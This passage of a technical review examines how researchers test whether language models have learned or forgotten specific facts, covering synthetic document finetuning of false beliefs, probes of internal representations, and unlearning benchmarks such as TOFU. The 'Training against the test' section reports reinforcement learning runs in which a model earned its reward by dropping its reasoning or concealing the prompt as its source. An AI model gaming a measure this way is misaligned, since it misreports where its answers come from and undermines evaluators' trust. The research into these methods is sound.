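A tester who asked only the direct question would have concluded that stating the facts worked slightly better than implying them. On the indirect questions, the model trained on stated facts did little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two animals. Using a larger model didn't help either. Llama 3 70B answered 35.0% of the two-step questions correctly after training on stated facts, compared with 91.2% after training on implied ones.

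Zhang and colleagues explain this by how the model can predict the next word. When "Copperton" follows "Andoria" in every passage, the model can predict it from the nearby words. Its error is then as low as it can get, which leaves further training almost nothing to correct. In the implied text, several cities appear with the country equally often, so the nearby words don't single out the right one, and the model can improve only by linking the country to its capital.

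They tested this explanation by finetuning Llama 3 8B on the stated facts, resetting the upper two thirds of its layers to their earlier values, and finetuning it again on the same text. In an earlier experiment, most of the word-pattern learning was in the middle layers, and the learning that supported reasoning was in the lowest third. After the reset and retraining, multiple-choice accuracy rose from 58.2% to 71.3% and two-step accuracy from 38.8% to 51.2%. This suggests that the word patterns had been interfering, although the scores were still far below those from implied text (98.8% and 92.5%).

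The implied passages resemble small multiple-choice puzzles, so some of the gain on multiple choice may come from practice with that format. The advantage was also smaller for real facts recently added to Wikipedia, where Llama 3 8B answered 74.6% of multi-step questions correctly after training on implied text and 61.3% after training on ordinary statements.

### Replacing a true association

Teaching a model that the WHO was founded in 1949 is harder than teaching it about Andoria, because the model has to unlearn its earlier answer, 1948. In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues published CounterFact, a set of false facts that tests this kind of replacement, along with an editing method called ROME.

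Suppose an edit changes a model's founding year for the WHO from 1948 to 1949. The edit passes the basic test if the model now gives the new object (1949) a higher probability than the true one (1948). This must also hold when the prompt is paraphrased. Other prompts check neighbouring subjects that share the original object. For example, the Organization of American States was also founded in 1948, and the edit should not change that date.

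These checks catch edits that work for only one wording or that change other associations too. But an edit can pass even if the model gives 1949 only a slightly higher probability than the old year. The model can also favor 1949 in every paraphrase without using it to work out when the WHO turned fifty.

### Belief depth

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) set a higher standard, *belief depth*, which is how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. They test whether the model uses the fact in related tasks (*generality*), whether it keeps to the fact when challenged (*robustness*), and whether its activations represent the fact the way they represent true ones.

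They used 24 false facts in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| After the cutoff | 5 | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |

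For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. They then tried three ways of implanting the fact in Llama 3.3 70B.

The first was prompting. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 prompts that presented the fact as convincingly as possible, and the researchers used the one that worked best. The second was AlphaEdit, a recent method that edits chosen weights directly. It takes single links between a subject and an object, so the researchers split each description into short statements of that form.

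The third was *synthetic document finetuning*, or SDF, which is further training on documents written as though the claim were true. A language model proposed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then wrote and revised individual documents. The researchers finetuned Llama on 40,000 of these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents came to about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 for each fact.

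A model that has learned a false fact should use it even in tasks that don't mention it. One false fact that researchers tested was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Without mentioning the temperature, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's spending on equipment maintenance. Another model judged whether each answer was consistent with the false fact or the true one, and the researchers excluded unclear answers.

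Prompting and SDF both did well on these tasks, except on some egregious facts. AlphaEdit did poorly, and often implanted one detail or consequence of a fact without the rest of it.

Even the unedited model often favored the false version of facts from after the cutoff. The true events were surprising, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and in the false versions they had not happened. A high score on these facts may therefore reflect only a reasonable guess, so testers have to compare it with the unedited model's score.

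Document variety mattered here, as it did for Chang and colleagues. When the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but reduced their variety, down to paraphrases of a single description, the model answered direct questions about as well as before but did much worse on the tests of generality. As with Andoria, direct questions did not show whether the model could use a fact or only repeat it.

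**Robustness.** The next tests checked whether the model held to the implanted fact when it was challenged. In one, the prompt stated that the model had just been finetuned on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that assumed the implanted fact. In a third, another model argued against the fact over four turns.

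The Kansas case shows how prompting and SDF differ. Voters rejected the amendment, but in the false version they approved it by 52% to 48%. When the models were told to say what they actually believed, the prompted model answered that the amendment had been defeated, while the SDF model still answered that it had passed. Finetuning had changed what the SDF model recalled, whereas the prompt had changed only the other model's answers and left the true association in its weights.

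SDF held up in this way for most facts outside the egregious grade. Longer reasoning made little difference. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens about six implanted facts and changed its position in no more than 10% of cases. Current models may have had little training in questioning what they have learned, so this result may not hold for later models.

The model did often drop the false fact when it appeared to run a web search and found a detailed account of the true one. Slocum and colleagues also ran the opposite test, giving the unedited model search results that supported the false fact. For most grades, it moved toward the falsehood about as readily as the edited model had moved toward the truth. These results therefore show how strongly models follow documents in the prompt, but they are little evidence of how firmly either model held its fact.

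**Internal representation.** The researchers trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones on unrelated subjects, then applied it to the implanted facts. Whether a fact had been implanted by prompting or by SDF, the probe usually classified the false version as true and the true version as false, except for the most egregious facts. Prompted models abandoned the same facts under pressure, so passing this probe is weak evidence that a model has learned anything lasting.

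A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted at once. The researchers added 20 facts they had not implanted, trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects, and tested it on the one left out. Unlike the first probe, this one could learn whatever distinguished implanted falsehoods from truths. It identified most of the false facts but missed all those from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it.

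Even when the probe succeeds, the model may not represent the fact as false. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have relied partly on this difference. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because probes have limits.

### The model with two laws of gravity

One of the egregious false facts was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. If the distance between two objects doubles, the force between them falls to a quarter under the true law and to an eighth under the false one. After SDF, the model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated this law, it marked the law as false.

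A tester who set only physics problems would conclude that the false law had replaced the true one, while one who asked only for a critique would conclude that the finetuning had failed. Most likely, the weights hold both associations and the prompt affects which one the model uses. Finetuning made the model usually apply the false law to physics problems, but it didn't erase what the model had learned from the many pretraining texts that rely on the true one.

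The gravity model may instead have picked out the boldest claim without recalling the correct law, because a request for a critique implies that something in the text is wrong. But given the same request, the Kansas model produced a confused objection about when an abortion ban had taken effect, then repeated that the amendment had passed. The request alone therefore doesn't make every model reject its implanted fact. A tester could ask the gravity model which law is correct. If it answers "inverse square" when the prompt doesn't mention that law, the true association is still in its weights.

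The gravity model was only a partial exception. In another test, the researchers showed models full descriptions of the true and false worlds and asked which was real. For egregious facts, models did not often choose the false world after either prompting or SDF. Across all 24 facts, the best predictor of success was the probability the original model had assigned to the false answer, which accounted for roughly 60% of the variation on most tests. The researchers needed more documents to implant less plausible facts, and the results were still less stable.

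*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that finetuning does not make beliefs easier to test. Researchers check an implanted belief with much the same methods as any other, and have the same trouble ruling out that the model is playing a role or that its answer depends on the context.

Slocum and colleagues found some evidence that SDF models are not just role-playing. They told an unedited model to pretend that a false fact was true, and it kept up the pretence on direct questions but not when asked to examine its own reasoning. It also tended to drop the pretence when a false answer would cause harm. For subtle facts and those from before the cutoff, SDF models kept to the false fact much more often in the same situations, so pretence is an unlikely explanation for those two kinds of fact. The evidence is weaker for gravity, where the answer changed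 with the type of question.

### Believing whatever the prompt says

SDF needs new training for every fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to treat any statement inside a special tag in its prompt as existing knowledge. They generated about 10,000 false facts, each with its own set of documents. During finetuning, each document followed a tag containing its fact, and the model learned to predict only the document. At test time, they put a new fact in the tag and asked ordinary questions.

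The *belief rate* is the share of answers in which the model acts on the fact without mentioning the tag or prompt, even in its written reasoning. An answer that begins "According to the provided facts" doesn't count. On simple questions about facts it had not trained on, Qwen3-8B's belief rate was 0.09 before finetuning, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1.

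The method worked less well in other settings. On false facts from two public datasets, the rate was about 0.6 after training on 4,000 facts, compared with 0.76 for new facts from the researchers' own generator. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the fact about 90% of the time, but mostly by openly following the tag. At most 20% of its answers acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt.

The finetuned model also gave up its false belief more easily than models trained with ordinary SDF. In one test, the user twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted its answer. The finetuned model kept to a false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original Qwen3-8B. Models trained on a single fact through SDF kept to it even more often.

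These results complicate the idea of belief depth. A model that reasons from a false fact, defends it and never mentions the prompt would pass many of the tests for a learned association, even though the fact is in the prompt. The researchers chose their training settings so that the model would not believe the fact when the tag was missing. Training gave the model a general habit of treating tagged statements as known. To show that a model has learned one particular association, a tester has to remove the prompt and check that the association remains.

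### Looking for signs of disbelief

A model might also go along with a tagged fact while representing it internally as false. To look for this, Sutradhar and Roger used the *Jacobian lens*, a refinement of the logit lens. Before applying the model's output matrix to an earlier layer, it multiplies that layer's activations by a matrix that estimates how changes there affect the final layer:

$$\text{token scores} = \mathbf{W}\,\mathrm{norm}(\mathbf{J}_l \mathbf{h}_l)$$

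Here $\mathbf{h}_l$ is the list of activations at layer $l$, $\mathbf{J}_l$ is their estimated effect on the final layer, norm is the rescaling the model usually applies before its output, and $\mathbf{W}$ is the output matrix. The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table shows the average count across the middle layers, measured just after the model read the fact.

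| Model and fact | Falsity words among the top ten |
|---|---|
| Original model, true fact | 0.007 |
| Original model, false fact | 0.534 |
| SDF model, the false fact it trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF model, a false fact it did not train on | 0.324 |
| Tag-trained model, true fact in the tag | 0.010 |
| Tag-trained model, false fact in the tag | 0.013 |

The original model clearly separates true facts from false ones, so the lens can detect disbelief in at least some cases. This difference almost disappears in the tag-trained model, even with a new lens fitted to each finetuned model. Finetuning is therefore unlikely to have merely changed the activations into a form that the original lens could not decode.

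However, a low count doesn't establish belief. When the researchers put false statements in the prompt without the tag, the count was 1.74 for the original model but only 0.31 to 0.34 for the finetuned ones. Finetuning had lowered the count in general, even for statements the model had no reason to accept. The count was also almost uncorrelated (0.03) with how often the model kept to each tagged fact after two challenges.

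### Training against the test

After the finetuning, Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to stop the model from mentioning the tag. The model received a reward of 1 if it acted on the fact without naming the tag or prompt as its source, and 0 otherwise. This training raised the belief rate further, and on some tests the model nearly matched ordinary SDF. The model also kept to its answer in 55% of the challenged conversations, up from 47%.

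But the reward is defined almost the same way as the belief rate, and Sutradhar and Roger warn that training against a measure makes it harder to trust. A model can earn the reward by coming to treat the fact as known, but it can also earn it by learning not to say where the fact came from, which would raise the belief rate without strengthening the belief.

Their failed attempts show how this can happen. In one run, the model came to write almost no reasoning, which left it few chances to mention the tag, and its belief rate reached 1.0. An earlier version of the reward gave credit for indirect references to the prompt. The model then acted on the fact 95% of the time, but it cited the prompt in 78% to 93% of its answers to direct questions.

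The researchers tried to limit the problem by testing on kinds of questions they had not used in training and by reading the activations. Neither fully solves it, since a habit of not mentioning the tag can carry over to new questions. The conversations in which the model was challenged are better evidence because the reward did not directly train it to withstand contradiction.

### A blurred sense of what is real

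Implanting a fact can also affect what a model accepts about unrelated things. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things were real or fictional and measured the probability of "real" relative to "fictional". Some were real, such as the mineral olivine, and others were inventions that no model had seen, such as a mineral called "orrenite". The score is the average for the real things minus the average for the invented ones, so 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none.

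| Model | Probability of "real", real things | Probability of "real", invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| SDF on one false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Tag-trained | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

Each SDF model was trained on documents about a single false fact, yet on average these models assigned invented things about a one-in-three chance of being real. They still recognized real things, and they did much better with well-known fiction such as Hogwarts, where the separation was 0.925. This training mostly damaged their ability to reject unfamiliar names. Tag training did less harm, perhaps because the model learned to accept false claims only with the tag.

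A model that has become more likely to accept false claims in general will also score higher on questions about the implanted one. If finetuning makes a model say that the WHO was founded in 1949, the tester should also ask it about other false claims that were not in the training documents. If it now accepts many of those, its apparent belief in the 1949 date may be partly due to this general change.

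## What do questions reveal about an association that was meant to be removed?

When developers try to remove an association, the easiest check is to ask the model about it. A correct answer suggests that the association is still there, but a model that answers wrongly may still have it. Over time, testers have moved from asking a few direct questions to asking thousands, many of them indirect.

### Forgetting Harry Potter

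In a well-known early attempt, *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books from a 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The obvious method, penalizing the model whenever it correctly predicts the next word of the books, has two problems. First, most of those predictions have little to do with Harry Potter. If Harry introduces himself with "My name is", penalizing "Harry" mostly damages the model's ability to predict how people give their names. Second, a model that learns not to name Ron as Harry's best friend may name Hermione instead.

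Eldan and Russinovich wanted to train the model on *generic predictions*, meaning the words it would have predicted if it had never read the books. They found these in two ways. One was to train a copy of the model further on the books and see which tokens became more likely:

$$v_{\mathrm{generic}} = v_{\mathrm{baseline}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(v_{\mathrm{reinforced}} - v_{\mathrm{baseline}}\right)$$

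Each v is a list of token scores before softmax. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the formula lowers only the scores that rose with the extra training. The paper sets α to 5. Suppose the original model scores "Ron" at 10 and "Sarah" at 6 as the next word, and the further-trained copy scores them at 11 and 5.5. The generic score for "Ron" is 10 − 5 × 1 = 5, while "Sarah" stays at 6, so "Sarah" becomes the training target.

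This doesn't work if the original model is already almost certain of "Ron", because extra training can hardly raise the score. Eldan and Russinovich therefore also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and expressions specific to the books, with a generic replacement for each. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" became "Skyball". They ran the original model on the altered text and applied the formula to its predictions. They then finetuned the model to make the resulting predictions on the unaltered text. They aimed to break the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic" while leaving the name itself alone.

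"Who's Harry Potter?" describes an attempt to make a language model forget the Harry Potter books. To test the result, the researchers chose 30 prompts, such as "Harry Potter studies", and sorted the likely next tokens by hand into those specific to the books and generic ones. After unlearning, the average probability of the specific tokens fell from 0.244 to 0.006. For "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" as the next token fell from 0.22 to zero (to four decimal places). On 300 longer prompts, a score for how much the completions revealed about the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Scores on general benchmarks fell only slightly.

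An average probability of 0.006 for book-specific tokens could come from one prompt that still gave them a probability of 0.18 and 29 prompts that gave them none. Eldan and Russinovich found some leaks themselves. When they asked for the insult for people with non-magical parents, the model still answered "Mudblood". They released the model so that others could look for more leaks.

In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) asked the model ten questions. Two answers mentioned Harry Potter and two came close, one of them with a villain called "Voldemar Grunther". In one answer, the model correctly said that "muggle" comes from the Harry Potter books but named Terry Pratchett as their author. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that when asked in Russian, the model named J. K. Rowling as the author. The answer about Pratchett therefore didn't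 mean the true association was gone.

These tests are small, but a few correct answers are enough to show that some associations survived. It is harder to tell how much was removed, because nobody had a version of Llama 2 trained without any text about Harry Potter for comparison. Such a model might also have sometimes continued "Harry Potter studies" with "magic".

### TOFU and its invented authors

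Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, on topics such as birthplace, parents and books. In a first draft, most of these authors were born in the 1970s and many of their book titles contained words like "echoes" and "whispers", which would have made the answers easier to guess. For the final version, Maini and colleagues therefore chose details such as birth year in advance and took title words from real books.

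They finetuned a model on all 200 authors and then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. For the reference model, they finetuned another copy of the pretrained model on only the authors to be retained. This takes little compute because the model learns the facts about the authors during finetuning, so they don't have to repeat the pretraining.

TOFU's main measure is the *truth ratio*, which starts from a simple comparison between a wrong answer and the right one:

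$$\frac{P(\text{wrong answer} \mid q)}{P(\text{right answer} \mid q)}$$

A value below 1 means that the model prefers the truth, so the scale runs in the opposite direction to most contrast scores. Maini and colleagues make three changes. They replace the right answer with a paraphrase, $\tilde{a}$, because the model trained on the original wording. They average over a set of five wrong answers, $\mathcal{A}$, all in the same form as the paraphrase. And they correct for length by raising each probability to the power of one over the number of tokens, which gives the geometric mean per token:

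$$R_{\mathrm{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{\hat{a} \in \mathcal{A}} P(\hat{a} \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

One of the invented authors, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction. The paraphrased answer is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and one wrong answer replaces the genre with "Romance". Suppose the paraphrase has 12 tokens and a probability of 0.069, so its per-token value is the twelfth root, 0.8. If the five wrong answers have per-token values of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, their average is 0.4 and the truth ratio is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. If unlearning lowers the paraphrase's value to 0.6 and raises the wrong answers' average to 0.57, the ratio becomes 0.57 / 0.6 = 0.95.

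As with Srey and colleagues' score, correcting for length can make a strong preference look weak. Suppose a right and a wrong answer each have ten tokens and differ only in the last, which is 100 times as probable in the right answer. The wrong answer's per-token value is still 0.63 times the right answer's.

A successfully unlearned model need not have ratios near 1. A model that was never trained on text about Carmen Montenegro may still assign a higher probability to romance as her genre than to historical fiction. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) compared two versions of an unlearning method and found that one produced more ratios close to 1. The other was a better match for the reference model, which also produced more extreme ratios.

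### Forget quality

Maini and colleagues compare all the ratios at once. They compute the truth ratio of every question in the forget set for both the unlearned model and the reference model. For any value x, let $F_U(x)$ be the share of the unlearned model's ratios that are at or below x, and $F_R(x)$ the same share for the reference model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two:

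$$D = \max_x \left| F_U(x) - F_R(x) \right|$$

*Forget quality* is the test's p-value, which is roughly the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. With n questions per model, the test rejects that assumption at significance level α if

$$D > \sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\right)} \cdot \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}}$$

The p-value is the α at which the two sides are equal. Squaring both sides and solving for it gives

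$$p \approx 2\exp(-nD^2)$$

which is also the approximation in *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026). For the 400 questions about 20 authors, a gap of 0.05 gives a forget quality of about 0.74, a gap of 0.1 gives 0.04, and a gap of 0.2 gives 0.0000002. Researchers read a high value as successful unlearning, although strictly it means only that the test failed to find a difference.

The measure gives the expected results in clear cases. When Maini and colleagues compared reference models on authors that none of the models had trained on, the p-values were between 0.77 and 0.99. Comparing a model trained on all 200 authors with a reference model gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

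None of the four unlearning methods tested in TOFU did well. With two authors to forget, none reached 0.05. With more authors, some models scored high but were no longer usable. One answered a question about an author's career with a phrase that ended in "running running running". A model that produces gibberish may give right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities, so its truth ratios can resemble the reference model's. TOFU therefore also reports *model utility*, the harmonic mean of nine scores on retained authors, real authors and general facts, so one very low score pulls the figure down.

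Later work has tested the measures themselves. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) trained 30 models with the information in question and 30 without it, and checked how well 12 measures told them apart. In a similar test, *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) gave the truth ratio an AUROC of 0.947, meaning it nearly always ranked a model with the information above one without it. However, the truth ratio scored only 0.234 out of 1 on whether its result held up after brief retraining. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that a forget-quality test based on answer probabilities can give very different results depending on whether it uses the original answer or a paraphrase.

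### Indirect questions

TOFU's questions ask about each fact directly, but people often reach a fact through other facts. Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, built such indirect questions from what a model could say before unlearning. They asked the model about one subject, such as Stephen King, and turned its answers into triples. Then they asked about the people and things in those triples, following up on fewer new ones at each step. After three steps they had about 140 items per subject.

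The direct question "Who wrote *The Shining*?" uses one link, while "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" uses two. The test also includes three-link questions and versions that refer to a person or thing in the chain by another name. Shah and colleagues kept only questions that the model could answer before unlearning, so a wrong answer afterwards couldn't be because the model had never learned the fact.

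Researchers tried 12 methods for unlearning facts about celebrities on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows how often the models still answered correctly. ULD subtracts the token scores of an assistant model trained on the forget set. The task-vector method trains the model further on the forget set and then subtracts the resulting change in its weights.

| Model | One link | Two links | Three links |
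|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.6% | 97.2% | 84.1% |
| ULD | 11.2% | 18.7% | 28.1% |
| Prompt telling the model it no longer knows the subject | 14.7% | 19.2% | 28.5% |
| NPO | 16.2% | 22.9% | 30.7% |
| Task vectors | 28.3% | 44.5% | 54.1% |
| Average of all 12 methods | 20.1% | 27.0% | 33.9% |

Accuracy after unlearning rises with the number of links in a question, even though the original model was least accurate on three-link questions. On average, the unlearned models kept 20% of the original accuracy on direct questions and 40% on three-link questions. Using other names for the intermediate items raised the two-link average by another 2.4 percentage points.

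The prompt is pure suppression, yet it did better on direct questions than every method except ULD.

Shah and colleagues also ran the test on TOFU's invented authors. There, ULD had a forget quality of 0.96 but still answered 20.1% of two-link questions and 30.2% of three-link questions correctly. Some of those answers may be guesses, but the published scores don't show how many because they compare each method with the original model, not with a reference model.

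The model's activations may explain why indirect questions work better. For direct questions, the model mostly identified the answer in its middle layers. For two-link questions, it identified the book in layers 1 to 11 and the author in layers 12 to 32. Unlearning may disrupt the route that direct questions use but not the other one, though Shah and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation.

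### Stored or inferred?

A correct answer to an indirect question may not show that the association is still in the weights, because the model could have inferred the answer from facts it was supposed to keep. For example, a model that has lost the fact that the WHO was founded in 1948 can still calculate the year if it retains the fact that the WHO turned fifty in 1998.

The objection is weak for the Jack Torrance question. Even if the model can identify Torrance as the protagonist of *The Shining*, it still needs the link from the book to King to name the author, and unlearning was meant to remove that link. The model might instead link Torrance directly to King, but if the aim is to forget everything about King, unlearning should have removed that link too.

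In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (unrelated to the paper by Reisizadeh and colleagues), Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) instead count a fact as unlearned only if nobody can infer it from other facts the model retains. For example, a model might answer that Mount Fuji is not a volcano but still retain the facts that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters.

They chose 200 facts for each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, from a database of over a million triples. After unlearning, they asked the model about related triples within three links of the target, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as options. They kept a triple if the model chose "Yes" with enough confidence, which they measured by the entropy of the three probabilities:

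$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy limit was 1 bit, which is the entropy of a model that gives "Yes" and "No" 50% each. A model that gives "Yes" 90% and the other two answers 5% each has an entropy of 0.57 bits. A stronger model, o4-mini, then received only the triples that passed and rated how well they supported the target fact on a scale from 0 to 5. The effectiveness score is the average relative fall in this rating, so a fall from 5 to 2 counts as 0.6.

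In most cases, effectiveness was at least 20% lower by this measure than when the judge saw only the model's answer about the target fact. In one setting, the effectiveness of gradient ascent on Qwen was 0.289 instead of 0.474. Removing the supporting facts as well also affects facts that the model should keep. The method with the highest effectiveness on Llama (0.904) preserved the model's earlier answers for only 17.5% of the neighbouring facts that it should have kept.

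In one example, the target was the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Unlearning raised the model's entropy on this fact from 0.25 to 1.13, above the limit. But its confidence remained high that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place, and the judge inferred the target from those two facts. These facts make the target likely but don't prove it, since a company can own buildings by many architects.

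Wei and colleagues avoid the objection by definition, since they count unlearning as having failed if the fact can still be inferred. This makes sense for privacy, because being able to work out someone's address is as bad for them as having it stored. But the judge makes the inference, not the tested model, and a reference model could fail in the same way. Their scores for the direct question are more useful for testing whether the association itself is in the weights.

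### How many facts do the questions cover?

A test can also miss surviving associations because none of its questions cover them. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) checked this for MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning news articles and books. Their system, LUCID, extracts triples from the forget set and treats each one as a fact to test. It found 24,763 facts in the news articles and 41,123 in the books. MUSE's questions covered 0.78% and 7.11% of them, respectively. These figures probably overstate coverage, because a fact counted as covered if a question merely involved both its subject and its object.

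LUCID then drops every triple that also occurs in the retain set, which removes about a third of the facts. A language model writes about four questions for each remaining fact, giving 69,609 questions on the news and 111,855 on the books.

Jiang and colleagues emphasize that LUCID finds far more surviving facts than MUSE does, but much of the difference is because LUCID has far more questions. The percentage drop in correct answers after unlearning is more informative. On the news articles, one version of NPO reduced correct answers from 33 to 19 (42%) on MUSE's questions and from 4,688 to 3,780 (19%) on LUCID's, so unlearning looked about twice as effective on the smaller test.

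Removing shared facts also made a large difference. A model unlearned with task vectors correctly answered 18,166 of the original 126,224 news questions, and 4,853 of the 69,609 left after this step. It was therefore right on about 24% of the questions that LUCID dropped, compared with 7% of those that remained. Counting the dropped questions would have penalized the model for facts it was supposed to keep.

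LUCID deals with part of the objection about inference by excluding facts that the retain set states outright, but it doesn't exclude facts that follow from several retained ones. It also misses repeated facts when it extracts them in a different form. It doesn't check what the model learned in pretraining. One unlearned model still answered that the Orkney Islands became part of Scotland in 1472, which it could have learned from many other texts. In a manual check, only 76% of the triples extracted from the news and 61% of those from the books were accurate.

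### One answer or many

Most unlearning tests, including Shah and colleagues' indirect questions, let the model choose the most likely token at each step and record that one answer. If an unlearned model gives 1950 a probability of 0.30 as the WHO's founding year and 1948 a probability of 0.05, such a test will record no leak. But chatbots usually sample from their probabilities, so a user who keeps asking may see the right year. If each answer has a probability p of containing it, the chance of at least one leak in k answers is

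$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With p = 0.05, this is 5% for one answer, 64% for 20 and 99% for 100.

*Leak@k* (2025) criticizes earlier work for averaging leakage over single answers, since this doesn't show how the risk grows with repeated attempts. It also points out that one sensitive token makes the next more likely, so a model may rarely begin an answer with the right token, but once it does, the rest can follow almost automatically. Answers to the same question can vary a lot. When Shostack asked the Harry Potter model twice what a muggle is, one answer mentioned a "harry harris series" and the other named Harry Potter.

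Repeated sampling needs a reference model even more than a single answer does. A model that has learned only that the WHO was founded in the mid-twentieth century might spread its guesses evenly over 20 years, giving 1948 a probability of 0.05. In 100 answers, it would then have a 99% chance of naming 1948 at least once. Naming 1948 is therefore evidence that the association survived only if the tested model does so more often than the reference model.

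Adversarial prompting can recover far more than ordinary questions do. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) found leaks in 72.8% to 84.3% of responses from unlearned models, several of which had a forget quality above 0.91, compared with 87.5% for the original model. Their automated grader agreed with a human check in only seven of ten cases. Translating the questions into seven other languages produced leakage of only 2.95%. The Russian questions about Harry Potter may have worked better because Llama 2 was probably trained on text about him in several languages, while TOFU's fictional authors appear only in English.

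### Refusals, nonsense and wrong answers

A model asked about Carmen Montenegro's genre might say it doesn't know, produce a string of repeated words, or answer "Romance". All three score zero for accuracy, but they can have very different causes.

A model may refuse to answer because it no longer has the association, or because it was trained to refuse. One of the methods in TOFU trains the model to answer questions about the forget set with one of about 100 phrases such as "I'm not sure". A tester should therefore look at the probabilities the model assigns to the right and wrong answers, even when it refuses. Nonsense answers suggest that unlearning has damaged the model. If the model also gives nonsense answers about authors it was supposed to remember, its failure on questions about Carmen Montenegro is weak evidence that it has lost that association in particular.

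A confident wrong answer is the hardest to interpret. The model may be guessing, as a reference model would, or it may have learned a false association in place of the true one. The Harry Potter model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director. When Shostack asked what a mudblood was, it said the word was a term for low-level players in a video game, a usage he could not confirm. Asking for the same fact several times can help distinguish a guess from a learned answer, because guesses should vary more.

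It is also unclear which of these outcomes developers should want. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) argues that an unlearned model should recognize that it lacks the information and say so, and proposes a method that makes refusals more frequent, including after a second round of conversation. A refusal is better for users than an invented answer. But a reference model finetuned to answer questions about authors may well invent a genre for Carmen Montenegro, so a model that refuses would behave less like the reference model than one that invents an answer.

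Refusals can reveal what developers tried to remove. If a model refuses to answer questions about Carmen Montenegro but invents details about an author whose name it has never seen, it must still be treating her name differently from an unfamiliar one. Testers can check for this by including unfamiliar names in the questions and reporting refusals, nonsense and wrong answers separately for each group of names. They should also keep the question format fixed, since a model that fails an open question may still pick the right answer from a list.

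## Do stronger tests recover a removed association or teach it again?

Asking a model questions is often not enough to tell whether unlearning removed an association or only suppressed it. A *relearning test* is meant to distinguish the two by briefly training the unlearned model and checking whether the information returns. But this training can also teach the model the information again. If a tester finetunes the model on "The WHO was founded in 1948" and it then answers 1948, the date may have remained in its weights after unlearning, or the model may have learned it from the test.

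Deeb and Roger designed a relearning test meant to avoid teaching the model the association again, and concluded that common unlearning methods mostly hide what models learned in pretraining. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) object that tests of this general kind can put new information into a model, and that the results depend heavily on how the questions are formatted.

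### Removal as zero information

A thought experiment illustrates Deeb and Roger's definition of removal. Suppose a coin toss had decided whether the WHO was founded in 1948 or 1949, and every book and web page gave whichever year came up. A developer trains a model on those texts and then makes it unlearn the date. If the date is gone, someone who examines the final weights can only guess which year it was. The weights would still differ a little between training runs because training involves chance, but the differences would be unrelated to the year.

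If Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method, the condition is

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

The left side is the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer. If the answer is one of two equally likely years, its uncertainty is 1 bit. If someone could always read the right year from the weights, the mutual information would be 1 bit. If they were right 75% of the time, it would be at least 0.19 bits.

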